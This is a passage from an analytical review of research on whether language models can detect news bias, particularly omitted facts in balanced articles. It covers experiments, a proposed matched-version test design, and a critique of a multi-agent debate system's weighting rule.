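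People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, some with planted errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. According to a summary of the experiment, PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they missed two thirds of the erroneous messages on average. The experiment suggests that omissions need not be harder to catch than other errors, but it doesn't show that physicians would beat a model at finding them, because the messages were different from the clinical notes.

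### Judging a candidate and thinking of one

Fact-by-fact checking works if something produces the right facts to check. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, studied that step separately. In one experiment, they gave models 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged the words one at a time or listed all the words that fit. Both tasks used the same words and rule, so any difference in results came from having to produce the whole set.

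| Model | F1, judging each word | F1, listing the words | F1, listing with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.769 | 0.483 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.932 | 0.673 | 0.976 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.961 | 0.881 | 0.964 |

The models could express the rules correctly but had trouble applying them to a whole list at once. When Chen and colleagues asked three smaller Qwen models to write each rule as a short computer program, the programs picked out the right words almost perfectly. Reasoning let GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 go through the words one by one, which made their lists almost as accurate as when they judged each word separately.

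Reasoning helped less when there was no simple rule to apply. The researchers asked the same two models to write tests for a program from a description of what it should do, then measured how well the tests separated correct programs from faulty ones. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8's F1 rose from 0.650 to 0.864, still below the 0.960 it reached when judging programs directly. GPT-5.1 did not improve. Deciding which facts a budget story needs is more like writing those tests than like finding double letters, because there is no rule for listing them.

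Another experiment was closer to reviewing an article. Models received a proposed list of words with a given meaning and had to correct it. Some lists contained two wrong words, and others lacked two right ones. Qwen2.5 7B caught 70.6 percent of the wrong words but only 10.0 percent of the missing ones. For the 14B model, the figures were 86.0 and 14.8 percent.

The 72B model recovered 37.5 percent of the missing words, but mostly by suggesting far more words. It proposed an average of 5.46 additions to lists that were already complete, compared with about 1.1 for the smaller models. Some of those additions may have been valid, because the reference dictionary doesn't list every synonym. But a model that always suggests additions will sometimes name a missing word by chance. A model that listed possible gaps in every news article would be hard to use, because it would list them whether or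 not anything was missing.

GPT-5.1 did better when it was given a rule and all 15 candidate words. It removed 94.3 percent of the wrong words and restored 63.6 percent of the missing ones. But it also added words to 54.4 percent of the lists that were already correct, and removed words from 64.0 percent of them. After subtracting these false alarms, Chen and colleagues could not distinguish its detection of missing words from zero, while its detection of wrong words remained clearly above zero. The correction probably understates how many omissions GPT-5.1 found, because adding any wrong word to a correct list is easier than guessing the particular word that is missing. Still, stronger models are better at finding omissions but also more likely to report ones that don't exist, so a higher detection rate alone is weak evidence of progress.

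Chen and colleagues also give a logical reason for the difference, which applies to people as much as to models. A reviewer who can always tell whether a given item belongs on a list can find a wrong entry by checking each one on the page, but has to think of a missing entry before checking it. The reviewer can't be sure the list is complete without going through every possible item or knowing how many there should be.

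In the budget story, a reader can check the 20 percent figure with one look at the accounts. To find the omission, the reader first has to ask whether the council counted the same staff in both years, and can then check that in the accounts just as easily.

### How far these results apply to news

These studies compared omissions with inserted lines, false or altered statements, and wrong list entries, but not with loaded wording, and none of them tested news articles. Loaded words should be at least as easy to find as those errors, since a reader often needs no source to recognize them. Models therefore probably also check what is present better than they find what is absent when they read news, though the detection rates may differ.

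The biggest difference is that someone judging a clinical note has the transcript, which contains every fact the consultation established, while someone judging a single news article has no complete record of the event. The four-step method would not work on the stripped budget story, because the list of facts could come only from the article itself. The article would then contain every fact on the list, so it would pass.

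Some news reports can be compared with their source, such as a speech, a court ruling or a published budget. Checking the budget story against the council's accounts would be much like the clinical test. But a press release or a politician's speech is itself selective, so an article can include everything in it and still mislead. For many other stories, the missing fact would have to come from other coverage.

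The second difference is that some omissions are legitimate, since even a good clinical note leaves out some of what the patient said. When Fox and colleagues extended their rule from critical facts to those of medium importance, it caught 59.0 percent of the flawed notes but also flagged 35.7 percent of the complete ones. Reporters leave out far more, because a two-hour council meeting might produce hundreds of facts and the story about it might be only six sentences long.

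The fact-by-fact method already had trouble with real notes. The researchers tried it on 261 notes from commercial products, which were missing more facts than the constructed ones. False alarms rose from 2.7 to 22.4 percent for the four-step method and from 6.2 to 44.2 percent for the single prompt. Some of these alarms may have been real omissions that earlier reviewers missed. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2 percent of the notes with a known omission, with a false alarm rate of 5.2 percent. A version for news would need new thresholds too, and setting them requires articles that people agree are complete.

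Checking for missing information would also require agreement on which facts matter. When two models graded the importance of the same clinical details without a written standard, their kappa was only 0.177. Two models with a detailed rubric reached 0.662, although they were a different pair and graded different details. Doctors can write such a rubric because they broadly agree on what a clinical note is for, but Hale's and Brandt's supporters may not agree on what a budget story is for. Checking only facts that bear on the article's main claim would narrow that disagreement.

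Even with a good source and an agreed list, the method would catch only omissions. The reordered budget story contains the $1.6 million in its last sentence, so the story would pass a check for that fact. Similarly, in 57 pairs of clinical notes, the researchers removed the main statement of a fact but left a second mention elsewhere in the note, usually under a different heading. The four-step method flagged none of these notes, and the single prompt flagged four.

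A model without a source can still look for signs that something may be missing. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), which describes a system for detecting misinformation, uses a language model to sort omissions into types. The examples in its prompt include leaving out comparative data to exaggerate or play down a statistic, and leaving out an event's background. A model with such a list could read that spending rose 20 percent and flag that the two years' figures may not cover the same things. That flag would be as reasonable for the stripped story as for an article in which the figures were comparable and the reporter had left out nothing important.

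The model then has to recognize that it can't answer the question. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests a related skill, which is deciding whether the answer is "no" or "unknown" when the evidence doesn't mention something. The stripped story doesn't mention an accounting change, but a short news report might not mention one even if it had happened, so the omission is no evidence that the council's categories stayed the same. A model with only the article could accurately answer that the wording is even and that it can't tell whether the 20 percent figure is a fair comparison. It can't give that answer if it has to choose between left, center and right.

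## How can one test whether balance hides bias from a model?

Suppose a model labels 100 biased articles neutral, and 80 of them quote both parties. The quotes may not have caused the errors. If 80 percent of all the biased articles in the test set quote both parties, the model misses two-sided and one-sided articles equally often. Even if it missed the two-sided ones more often, the reason could be their wording, because reporters who take care to quote both parties probably avoid loaded words too.

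*Measuring what Matters* (2025), which examines whether benchmarks for language models measure what they claim to, recommends checking whether a model's failures correlate with something other than the ability being tested. Sorting the failures by hand is a start, but it can't identify their cause. In *MABPD* (2026), several models debate an article's bias. This system missed 341 biased articles in a collection of 4,121. The researchers sorted 100 of the misses and attributed 46 to omission, 32 to the choice of sources and 22 to subtle framing. These figures fit the idea that models miss slant when it is conveyed without loaded words, but they cover only the misses. Omission may be just as common among the biased articles that the system caught, and the three categories don't show which articles quoted both parties.

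### Four versions of one article

A researcher can separate the possible causes by testing a model on four versions of the budget story. The complete, stripped and one-sided versions already exist. The fourth quotes only Hale and leaves out the $1.6 million explanation.

| | Explanation present | Explanation removed |
|---|---|---|
| Hale and Brandt quoted | Complete | Stripped |
| Only Hale quoted | One-sided | One-sided and stripped |

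The model rates each version in a separate conversation, from 1 (no bias) to 6 (strong bias). The omission effect is the rating without the explanation minus the rating with it. The test measures this effect twice, once with both quotes and once with Hale's alone, and then compares the two results:

interaction = (omission effect with one party quoted) − (omission effect with both parties quoted)

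If the interaction is near zero, removing the fact changes the model's rating by about the same amount whether or not the story quotes Brandt. If it is clearly positive, removing the fact changes the rating less when the story quotes both parties.

The mean ratings below are invented to show two results that are easy to confuse.

| | Explanation present | Explanation removed | Omission effect |
|---|---|---|---|
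| Model A, both quoted | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Model A, only Hale quoted | 3.4 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Model B, both quoted | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Model B, only Hale quoted | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Model A has an interaction of 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. Its rating changes a lot when Brandt's quote is missing but barely changes when the fact is missing, with or without the quote. Adding the quote lowers the rating of the stripped story from 3.5 to 1.9, but it lowers the rating of the complete story by the same 1.6 points, so the drop is not evidence that balance hides the omission.

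When only Hale speaks, Model B rates the story 1.0 point higher if the explanation is left out. When Brandt speaks too, the difference is only 0.1. The interaction is therefore 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, so balance hides the omission from Model B.

Both models would rate the stripped story as nearly neutral, so a test using only balanced articles could not distinguish them. Both overlook missing facts in such articles, but only Model B does so because of the balance. Hiding the quotes while the model assesses the facts might therefore help Model B but would not help Model A.

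Yes/no labels would lose the distinction. If every rating of 3.5 or higher counts as "biased", both models classify the one-sided, stripped version as biased and the other three as neutral.

A step from 1.8 to 1.9 on a rating scale may not mean the same as an equal step in the middle of the scale. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007), a statistical review, calls an interaction removable if transforming the scale makes it vanish. Model B's interaction is removable in principle, because removing the fact raises both of its ratings, from 1.8 to 1.9 and from 3.0 to 4.0. One common transformation, log((rating − 1) / (6 − rating)), stretches both ends of the scale. With this transformation, the two omission effects become 0.14 and 0.81, so the interaction remains. To remove it, a researcher would have to argue that the first increase is as large as the second. A smaller interaction might disappear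 under the same transformation, and a model that gives almost every article a 1 can't show masking.

### Ruling out other explanations

Model B's result could also come from counting how much support each party gets. In the one-sided story, only the accounting sentence helps Brandt's majority. When that sentence is removed, a model could raise its rating by a full point just because that support is gone, without detecting that the 20 percent figure is now misleading.

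To check for this, a researcher can add to all four versions a second sentence that helps Brandt but has no bearing on the figure, such as "The majority also reopened the town swimming pool in May." Another set of versions leaves out the pool sentence and keeps the accounting sentence. If both removals raise the rating equally, the model is responding to the loss of a sentence that helps Brandt. If removing the accounting sentence raises it more, the model is responding to something about the spending figure.

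In the one-sided version, the omission and the quote also both favor Hale, so the test needs another version that quotes only Brandt. In that version the omission still favors Hale but the quote favors Brandt, and a model that rates an article's overall lean might even lower its rating when the explanation is removed.

In a real article, the second quote may give readers some of the missing information. If Brandt had said that most of the increase was bookkeeping, the stripped story would mislead readers less, and a small omission effect would be correct. Brandt's actual quote is about libraries and road crews, so it leaves readers just as wrong about the money.

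An omission effect of 0.1 may be all one should expect from a model that doesn't have the council's accounts. The researcher should therefore run every version twice, once alone and once with the accounts in the prompt. If Model A still doesn't react to the omission when it has the accounts, the fault is in how it checks the article. If Model B has the accounts and reacts to the omission only when Hale is the only speaker, a lack of information can't explain the difference.

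### Adding the reordered version

The reordered story tests framing separately, because it contains the explanation but puts it last. The framing effect is the reordered story's rating minus the complete story's rating. Measuring this effect again with only Hale quoted would show whether balance also hides framing.

The reordered story also has a new headline, which could raise the rating by itself. A version with the old headline and the moved sentence would separate the effect of the headline from that of the order of the facts.

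Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, ran the closest published test of this part. A language model wrote nine versions of each of 60 English news articles, keeping the facts the same. It made light, medium and heavy edits of three kinds: changing evaluative words, changing which people the grammar puts in the foreground, and changing the order or prominence of information. Three other models, instructed that there might be no problem, then read one article at a time and identified the kind of framing, if any.

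| Model | F1, changed wording | F1, changed order | Unaltered articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.486 | 0.290 | 16.7% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.393 | 0.187 | 25.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.604 | 0.308 | 75.4% |

All three models identified changed wording better than changed order, though the two kinds of edit may not have been equally heavy. Kimi had the highest scores but also flagged three quarters of the unaltered articles. Some of those flags may be right, since the originals could have been slanted. Comparing ratings of matched versions avoids this problem, because any slant in the original is present in both. Liu did not vary who gets a quote, so the experiment doesn't show whether balance makes a changed order harder to notice.

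### Controls

Deleting a sentence does not always delete the fact. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A test that removes facts from news accounts needs the same search for leftover mentions. It also needs people from both parties to read the accounts and agree that readers should have the fact.

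The stripped story is 17 words shorter than the complete one, and a model might rate shorter articles differently. Another 17-word sentence can fill the gap, such as "The meeting took place in the main hall, started at seven and ended shortly after nine o'clock." Brandt's quote needs a similar replacement rather than a second quote from Hale, which would keep the length the same but strengthen the attack.

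The articles should not name their outlet, because the name alone can change a model's label. The researcher also needs many stories on different topics, with the omission helping the left in half of them and the right in the other half. Otherwise, a model that favors one side could seem better or worse at noticing omissions than it is.

The test should include some invented events, so that the model can't know the missing fact from its training. Before their headline experiment, Zhou and Zhang checked whether models knew the facts behind their 30 real events. Awareness ranged from 7.3 to 24.7 percent, and for 11 events they found none. Their results for real and invented events followed the same pattern, but that may not hold when a fact is omitted rather than a headline reworded, because a model that remembers the event could supply the missing fact.

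The researcher has to report how many complete, balanced articles the model rates as biased (false alarms) and how often it rates a stripped article as more biased than its complete version (the paired discrimination of the clinical study). The complete articles should include calm reports on heated subjects. The system in *MABPD* wrongly flagged 288 articles, mostly factual reports on partisan events and neutral stories about emotional subjects such as disasters and crime.

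Models can give different answers to the same question, so the test needs repeated runs. In the repeated GPT-4o runs by Wessel and colleagues, ratings of context bias had a standard deviation of about 0.45 points. The interaction combines four mean ratings, so with n runs per version its standard error is 0.45 × √(4/n), or 0.40 points for five runs. On a single story with five runs per version, an interaction of 0.9 points would be just over twice its standard error, but an omission effect of 0.1 points would be too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

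More runs reduce this noise but don't show whether the result holds for other stories. Sixty stories with five runs each give 60 separate pieces of evidence, and treating them as 300 would make the result look more certain than it is. Fox and colleagues avoided this mistake by combining repeated runs into one verdict per note and treating each consultation as a unit. Zhou and Zhang did not adjust for repeated ratings of the same event, and they acknowledge that a reanalysis could change the range of their estimates.

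People should rate the same versions, because a model's ratings don't reliably predict theirs. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), rewriting partisan news to reduce its bias changed models' bias ratings much more than people's. Each person should see only one version of a story, since anyone who has read the explanation in one version will notice that it is missing from another.

The human part would need nearly 60 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction of 0.9 points at the usual 5 percent significance level. This assumes that ratings are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 1.2, which corresponds to the average gap of 1.36 points between two raters in the experiment by Wessel and colleagues.

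Half of the participants should also see the accounts. If people with the accounts rate both stripped versions as biased but a model with the accounts rates the balanced one as neutral, the model is missing bias that people can see. If people show the same interaction as Model B, balance hides the omission from them too, and a model trained on their labels could learn the same error.

### What existing data can test

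No published study appears to vary balance and omission independently and have a model rate the resulting texts. Existing datasets cover parts of this test.

| Data | What it can test | Why it can't show masking |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentences (BABE) | Whether a model finds loaded words | A sentence rarely has room for two quotes, and it has no order of facts |
| Articles with labels that mostly follow the outlet (AllSides) | Whether a model agrees with those labels | The labels don't identify missing facts or two-sided quotation |
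| Rival articles on one event (BASIL) | Whether a model finds biased passages | The articles differ in many ways at once |
| Original and revised headlines | Whether a model notices a small edit | Headlines rarely quote two parties |
| Articles with altered framing and fixed facts | Whether a model detects changed wording or order | All versions contain the same facts |

Kennedy and colleagues themselves treat the AllSides labels as an outside reference and do not claim that each article has one true ideology.

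In BASIL, rival outlets' articles on the same event differ too much in length to serve as matched pairs. The *New York Times* articles that Fan and colleagues collected average 918 words and the *Huffington Post* articles 623, so the shorter ones leave out more facts even if they are no more slanted. The articles are more useful as material for building such pairs. If two outlets report a fact and the third does not, a researcher can check whether readers need it and then write versions of one article with and without it.

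*The MediaSpin Dataset* (Verma and Jaidka, 2026) has much more closely matched pairs. It contains 78,910 headlines that five outlets changed after publication, about three quarters of them from the *Washington Post*. GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled each edit for 13 kinds of bias and marked whether the edit added or removed that bias.

| Label | Edits that added it | Edits that removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 4,413 | 9,442 |
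| Slant | 33,669 | 3,242 |

Even a short edit can change several things. One outlet changed "Close to a Million in U.S. Could Be Tested for Coronavirus This Week" to a version that ends with "Health Official Says". The dataset labels this edit as removing a bias, because the headline now cites a source. But the new version also drops "in U.S.", so a model that rates the two headlines differently could be reacting to either change.

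The labels are a bigger problem because GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them, so scoring another model against them would measure agreement between models. Verma and Jaidka checked a sample of 509 labels by hand and report 84.9 percent agreement overall, but only 80 percent for omission. The most common error was labeling an edit as adding bias when it had removed bias. Labeling errors may therefore account for part of the tenfold excess of added slant.

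A small classifier trained on the labels reached an F1 of 0.52 for omission and 0.71 for sensationalism. That fits the idea that omissions are harder to detect, although less reliable labels would also lower the score. Editors may also have revised a headline because the news had changed, in which case the first version omitted nothing known at the time. The pairs could still be used to test omission without balance if people who had read the articles relabeled some of the pairs.

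*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) pairs 6,000 news previews, each with a headline and an image, with the full articles, which makes it possible to check whether a preview misleads by leaving something out. The open models in the study often failed to compare the preview with the article. Like the revised headlines, these previews don't vary how many parties are quoted.

Wessel and colleagues released ratings that cover both omission and uneven treatment of sources, so a rough version of the two-by-two test is possible. A researcher could take the articles that people considered evenly sourced and check whether models' omission ratings fall further below people's on those articles than on the rest. The result would be weak evidence, because most combinations of article and definition have only one human rating, the raters couldn't see what was missing, and evenly sourced articles probably differ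 from the others in many ways.

The closest published design, from Gardiner, Tohidi and Haider's *Investigating the Impact of Media Bias on News Readers* (2024), used human readers and articles that GPT wrote about the Federal Reserve's interest rate increase of March 2023. The selection of facts could be positive, neutral or negative, and so could the framing. For a positive selection, GPT received 16 positive facts. For positive framing, it received four positive quotes and opinions and an instruction to write in a positive tone. The researchers dropped the two combinations with opposite selection and framing because they considered them unrealistic.

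The seven remaining kinds of article include negative facts in a neutral frame, which is close to the stripped budget story. Reading just one article with a slight bias in selection or framing changed people's views of the topic. The experiment did not measure how biased the article seemed to them, and no model rated the articles. Having a model rate them would be an easy first step, but the framing combined quotes with tone, so a difference in ratings would not show which one the model had responded to.

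## Do better prompts and debate between models help?

Researchers have tried to help models catch more bias by giving them lists of bias types, worked examples, steps to follow, separate roles, or other models to debate. With all of these methods, the model still sees only the article. They could help with the reordered budget story, which includes every fact, but they don't supply the $1.6 million missing from the stripped version.

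### Lists of bias types

In an early experiment, a small change in procedure made GPT-4 miss less bias but wrongly flag many more neutral statements. Menzner and Leidner (2024), in *Experiments in News Bias Detection with Pre-Trained Neural Transformers*, gave models about 1,550 news statements, two thirds of which people had labeled biased. When GPT-4 received the statements in blocks of ten, it missed 27 percent of the biased ones and flagged 26 percent of the neutral ones. When it received them one at a time, with the same instructions, it missed only 1.5 percent of the biased statements but flagged 78 percent of the neutral ones.

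GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.780 to 0.823, even though it now flagged more than three quarters of the neutral statements. Flagging every statement would have scored 0.793 on this set. The two researchers also ran GPT-3.5 in eight setups, such as without the definitions of bias, without the example, or with clearer steps. None did better than flagging everything. Removing the definitions cut the share of neutral statements flagged from 86 to 65 percent, but recall fell from 94.8 to 87.8 percent.

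A more detailed list of bias types can help models detect some kinds of bias. *Improved Models for Media Bias Detection and Subcategorization* (2024), by the same researchers, uses a prompt that defines 27 types, each with two example sentences. Compared with a coarser list, it raised GPT-3.5's recall on the BABE sentences from 47 to 53 percent and its precision from 60 to 65 percent. On BASIL, where most of the marked passages contain informational bias, recall fell from 40 to 36 percent and precision stayed at 31 percent.

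The 27 types include cherry-picking, false balance and a biased choice of sources, but a model may rarely use some of the types on its list. Across both datasets, GPT-4 labeled 775 sentences as word choice and 8 as source selection. Part of that difference reflects the data, since word choice was also the most common type in a sample that the researchers labeled by hand. They also note that some cherry-picking is impossible to spot without knowing about the event, as when a report mentions a protest but leaves out a larger counterprotest.

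Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, tested three open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters with a plain prompt, one with an expert's definition, and one with a full codebook of rules and borderline cases. On hyperpartisan news, which is openly and strongly one-sided, adding the definition raised Llama 3.1's average F1 from 0.678 to 0.738 and Mistral Nemo's from 0.686 to 0.740. The codebook helped further on full articles.

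When the task was to label news left, center or right, the definition slightly lowered scores and the codebook lowered them for all three models. Maggini and colleagues attribute this to the subjectivity of political leaning. The labels may also contribute, because one of the two datasets comes from AllSides. If an article's label mostly follows its outlet, better instructions for reading the text can't help a model much in predicting that label.

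Neither codebooks nor lists of types have had a test on balanced articles with a known omission.

### Worked examples

Putting annotated example articles in the prompt helps some current models considerably. In the test by Fettach and De Bie, ten examples raised DeepSeek-V4's F1 for naming the kinds of bias in an article from 0.448 to 0.654, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 0.543 to 0.679. The gains for GPT-5.6 and Mistral Medium 3.5 were too small to distinguish from chance. With three examples, only DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved significantly.

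Some of this improvement may come from learning how common each kind of bias is. Repeated claims appeared in 45 of the 50 articles, so a model that learns to report them almost everywhere will score higher. No model named exactly the right set of biases in more than 13 percent of articles, while the two annotators agreed on the full set in 36 percent.

Giving the models examples did not stop them from relying on conspicuous words. The excess reports of negativity and misused authority described earlier come from the runs with ten examples. Of the passages the models marked for those two kinds or for an idealized past, only 9.2 percent matched a passage in the final labels, compared with 26.9 percent for the other six kinds.

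More examples can also make results worse. When Maggini and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B one randomly chosen example per label, it reached an F1 of 0.751 on hyperpartisan articles. Its F1 fell to 0.623 with four and 0.587 with ten. Choosing the examples for variety did not reliably help. Kennedy and colleagues included solved examples in the prompts for all nine models they tested, and most still overused "center", but the study had no run without examples for comparison.

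### Step-by-step reasoning

Maggini and colleagues also had their models work through an article's sentiment, rhetoric, framing and ideology before choosing a label. Llama 3.1 scored well on full hyperpartisan articles with this prompt (0.792), but another kind of prompt did better in most of their tests. They suspect that the models were trained on too little text in some of the languages tested, and that asking for reasoning added little because the models often explained their answers anyway.

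Those were small models, and stronger ones may gain more. In the clinical and word-list experiments, reasoning helped when the model had a transcript to check or candidates to go through. A model given only the stripped budget story has neither, and it can reason carefully about the wording, the two quotes and the order of the sentences and correctly find nothing wrong.

### Separate roles

Another approach gives several copies of a model, called agents, different instructions. *NewsLens* (Bose, 2026) uses five agents: one checks facts, one reads the article as a progressive would, one reads it as a conservative would, one looks for propaganda techniques, and one combines the results. The two political readers don't see each other's answers, so neither can influence the other's. The last agent lists what each political reading misses and what both miss.

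This could be a good way to flag possible bias. A reader looking for reasons to defend Brandt's majority is more likely to ask what the extra money paid for than a reader asked for an overall verdict. But Bose tested the system on only 15 articles with a small model and did not check whether the facts it listed as missing were real or important. The system also cuts every article to its first 1,500 characters, about 250 words. If a longer article put its explanation at the end, as the reordered budget story does, the agents would never receive it and could report it as an omission.

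Bose measures how far the two political readings diverge by comparing their words:

divergence = 1 − (words in both readings) / (words in either reading)

Two readings that make the same point in different words would count as far apart. The score also depends heavily on the model. For one Al Jazeera article about Kashmir, it was 0.220 with Mistral 7B and 0.857 with Qwen2.5 3B. The score is therefore a poor measure of slant, although the lists of possible omissions may still be useful to someone who can check them.

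### How one debate system reaches a verdict

The system in *MABPD*, from September 2026, adds a formal way to settle disagreements. Three copies of Llama 3.3 70B examine a text separately. The wording agent looks for loaded language and other types of bias. The evidence agent looks for unsupported claims and loaded terms, with the help of a list of 793 such terms. The framing agent looks for features such as an us-against-them contrast. The system then proceeds as follows:

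1. A fixed formula combines the findings into a bias score from 0 to 1. Half of it comes from the wording agent and a quarter from each of the others.
2. If the score is below 0.30 and there is no quoted passage to support a charge of bias, the system answers "neutral". If the score is high and rests on quoted passages, it usually answers "biased".
3. In unclear cases, each agent submits a verdict, up to five supporting quotes from the text, its confidence, and a likely counterargument. A second formula weighs the verdicts.
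4. A final check can change "biased" to "neutral" but never "neutral" to "biased".

The agents submit their arguments once and don't reply to one another, so the "debate" is closer to a weighted vote. Each agent's vote counts as

weight = role × confidence × evidence factor

The role factor is 0.5 for the wording agent and 0.25 for each of the other two. The evidence factor depends on the verdict and the number of supporting quotes.

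| Supporting quotes | Factor for "biased" | Factor for "neutral" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 |
| One | 0.6 | 1 |
| Two | 0.85 | 1 |
| Three or more | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the wording agent answers "biased" with a confidence of 0.8 and three quotes, the evidence agent answers "biased" with 0.7 and two quotes, and the framing agent answers "neutral" with 0.6 and one quote. Their weights are 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.400, 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.149 and 0.25 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.150. "Biased" gets 0.549 of a total weight of 0.699, or 78.5 percent. It needs at least 50 percent, so the verdict is "biased".

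### What the system gains

The main test used 4,121 sentences from BABE, of which experts had labeled 2,299 biased and 1,822 neutral.

| Setup | Recall | Precision | Biased sentences missed | Neutral sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording agent alone | 54.0% | 90.1% | 1,057 | 136 |
| Three agents, no debate | 65.6% | 93.1% | 792 | 112 |
| Full system | 85.2% | 87.2% | 341 | 288 |

The full system found 716 more biased sentences than the single agent and wrongly flagged 152 more neutral ones. That tradeoff is good on BABE, where more than half of the sentences are biased, but it would be worse where bias is rarer. If 100 of 1,000 sentences were biased and the error rates stayed the same, the full system would find about 31 more biased sentences than the single agent and wrongly flag about 75 more neutral ones. Its precision would be about 37 percent, against 45 percent for the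 single agent.

The system scores close to classifiers trained on BABE, though it was not trained on BABE itself. On BABE's 1,000 test sentences, it scored a macro-F1 of 83.4 percent, compared with 84.1 percent for MAGPIE, a trained classifier from 2024. *HierBias* (2026) reports an F1 of 85.3 percent on BABE for a newer trained classifier, compared with 81.9 percent for an earlier method that only prompts a language model.

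A better model achieved about three quarters of the same gain without debate. On the same 1,000 sentences, the single Llama agent had an F1 of 65.2 percent, a single Qwen-3.5 model 80.0 percent, and the full Llama system 84.7 percent. Qwen-3.5 had higher precision than the full system (93.5 percent compared with 88.0) but lower recall (69.9 percent compared with 81.6).

Recall drops sharply without the debate step, but fixed rules then have to decide every case, and they call a sentence biased only on strong evidence. The drop therefore doesn't show that arguing helps. A fairer test would keep the three agents' answers and change only how the system combines them, for example by using a simple majority vote. *MABPD* acknowledges that this test is missing. The saved results don't include each agent's scores, and the online service that ran the model no longer offers the model, so nobody has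 measured the effect of the evidence factor by itself.

### Why the rule works against omission

The evidence factor is meant to prevent invented accusations. Language models can make up quotes, so the system checks that each cited passage appears in the text, at least approximately. An agent that alleges bias without such a passage has no influence, however confident it is. Agents that answer "neutral" keep some influence without a quote, because the system treats a thorough search that finds no sign of bias as evidence of neutrality.

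That reasoning works for loaded words, because an agent can search the whole text for them. It fails for a missing fact, which has no passage to quote. Suppose the wording agent suspects that the stripped budget story leaves out something about the 20 percent figure, and the framing agent finds the story neutral:

- Wording agent, "biased", confidence 0.8, no quote: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0 = 0
- Framing agent, "neutral", confidence 0.6, no quote: 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09

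"Neutral" wins with all of the weight, although the wording agent has twice the role weight and higher confidence. It would still win if the evidence agent also flagged possible bias, because 0.25 × 0.7 × 0 is also zero. The story might not even reach this stage, since a low score with no quoted passage leads straight to "neutral". The final check could not correct a wrong "neutral" verdict.

The wording agent could get around the rule by quoting "rose 20 percent" as its evidence. One quote raises its weight to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24, more than the framing agent's 0.09, so the verdict becomes "biased". But the complete version of the story contains the same three words. The check confirms only that the quote is in the text, so the same accusation would pass against an article that explains the figure in the next sentence.

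Quotes from both sides can change the verdict back to "neutral". Suppose the framing and evidence agents both answer "neutral" with a confidence of 0.6. If they cite no quotes, their combined weight is 0.18, which is less than the wording agent's 0.24, so the wording agent's answer wins. If each cites the remarks by Hale and Brandt as a sign of fairness, their factors rise to 1 and their combined weight to 0.30, so the verdict becomes "neutral". Under this rule, a two-sided article can give the agents more quotes to cite for neutrality, but they still can't quote what it omits as evidence of bias. *MABPD* does not report whether its agents cite quotes in this way.

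The scoring rule fits the developers' finding, described earlier, that omission was the largest category of misses, with 46 of the 100 they sorted. But that evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test items the study calls articles are single sentences averaging 31 words. Attributing a miss to omission therefore means judging text the model was not given. For example, the sentence "Administration spending rose 20 percent, from $10 million last year to $12 million" is identical in the complete and stripped budget stories, so nobody could tell from it alone whether the article omits the explanation.

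The labels make the attribution even odder. According to Fettach and De Bie, BABE's experts marked the words that carry the bias in each sentence. If they marked words in the sentences that the system missed, those sentences contained some visible sign of bias, whatever the surrounding articles left out.

### False alarms

The burden of proof does not prevent false accusations either. Most of the system's false alarms are factual reports on heated subjects. The strong words in these reports describe the event, but an agent can quote them as easily as a writer's own loaded language. For weaker cases, the final check asks the model to distinguish a writer's bias from factual reporting, but in 11 of 100 debate records the developers examined, the model deferred to a wording agent that was confident but wrong.

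The problem was worse on HyperPartisan, a set of 644 whole articles from a 2019 competition. The system found 88.8 percent of the articles people had labeled hyperpartisan, but its precision was only 61.4 percent. Its overall accuracy was 75.0 percent, so it must have flagged about a third of the articles that were not hyperpartisan. Some of those may have been mildly biased, because the system looks for any bias and the labels mark only extreme bias.

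*MABPD* compares its accuracy with the 82.2 percent achieved by a trained system from the 2019 competition. *Embedding-Based Approaches to Hyperpartisan News Detection* (2025) reports 92.6 percent for a more recent classifier, trained on a language model's numerical representations of the articles.

Of the two sets, only HyperPartisan has enough text to test the order of facts, but the developers cut 206 of its articles to their first 600 words. Accuracy was higher on the shortened articles than on the others (80.6 versus 72.4 percent), so the cut probably didn't cause the false alarms. But the system could not have noticed when a reporter put the most important explanation at the end of a long article.

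### Debate or more votes

The full system uses about 6.8 times as many tokens per item as the single agent and costs $0.0065 per item instead of $0.0010. Some of its gain might therefore come from querying the model more often. The software can poll the wording agent up to five times and take the majority answer, but the main test polled it once. The study includes no comparison at equal cost.

On other tasks, that comparison usually removes the advantage of debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models on mathematics, exam questions and common-sense questions. Debate among three agents over three rounds beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on every task except basic math, where models were already near the maximum score. But a majority vote among nine independent answers did as well as debate, and 2.3 points better on common-sense questions. *Debate or Vote*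 (2025) likewise found that simple voting accounts for most of the gains credited to debate.

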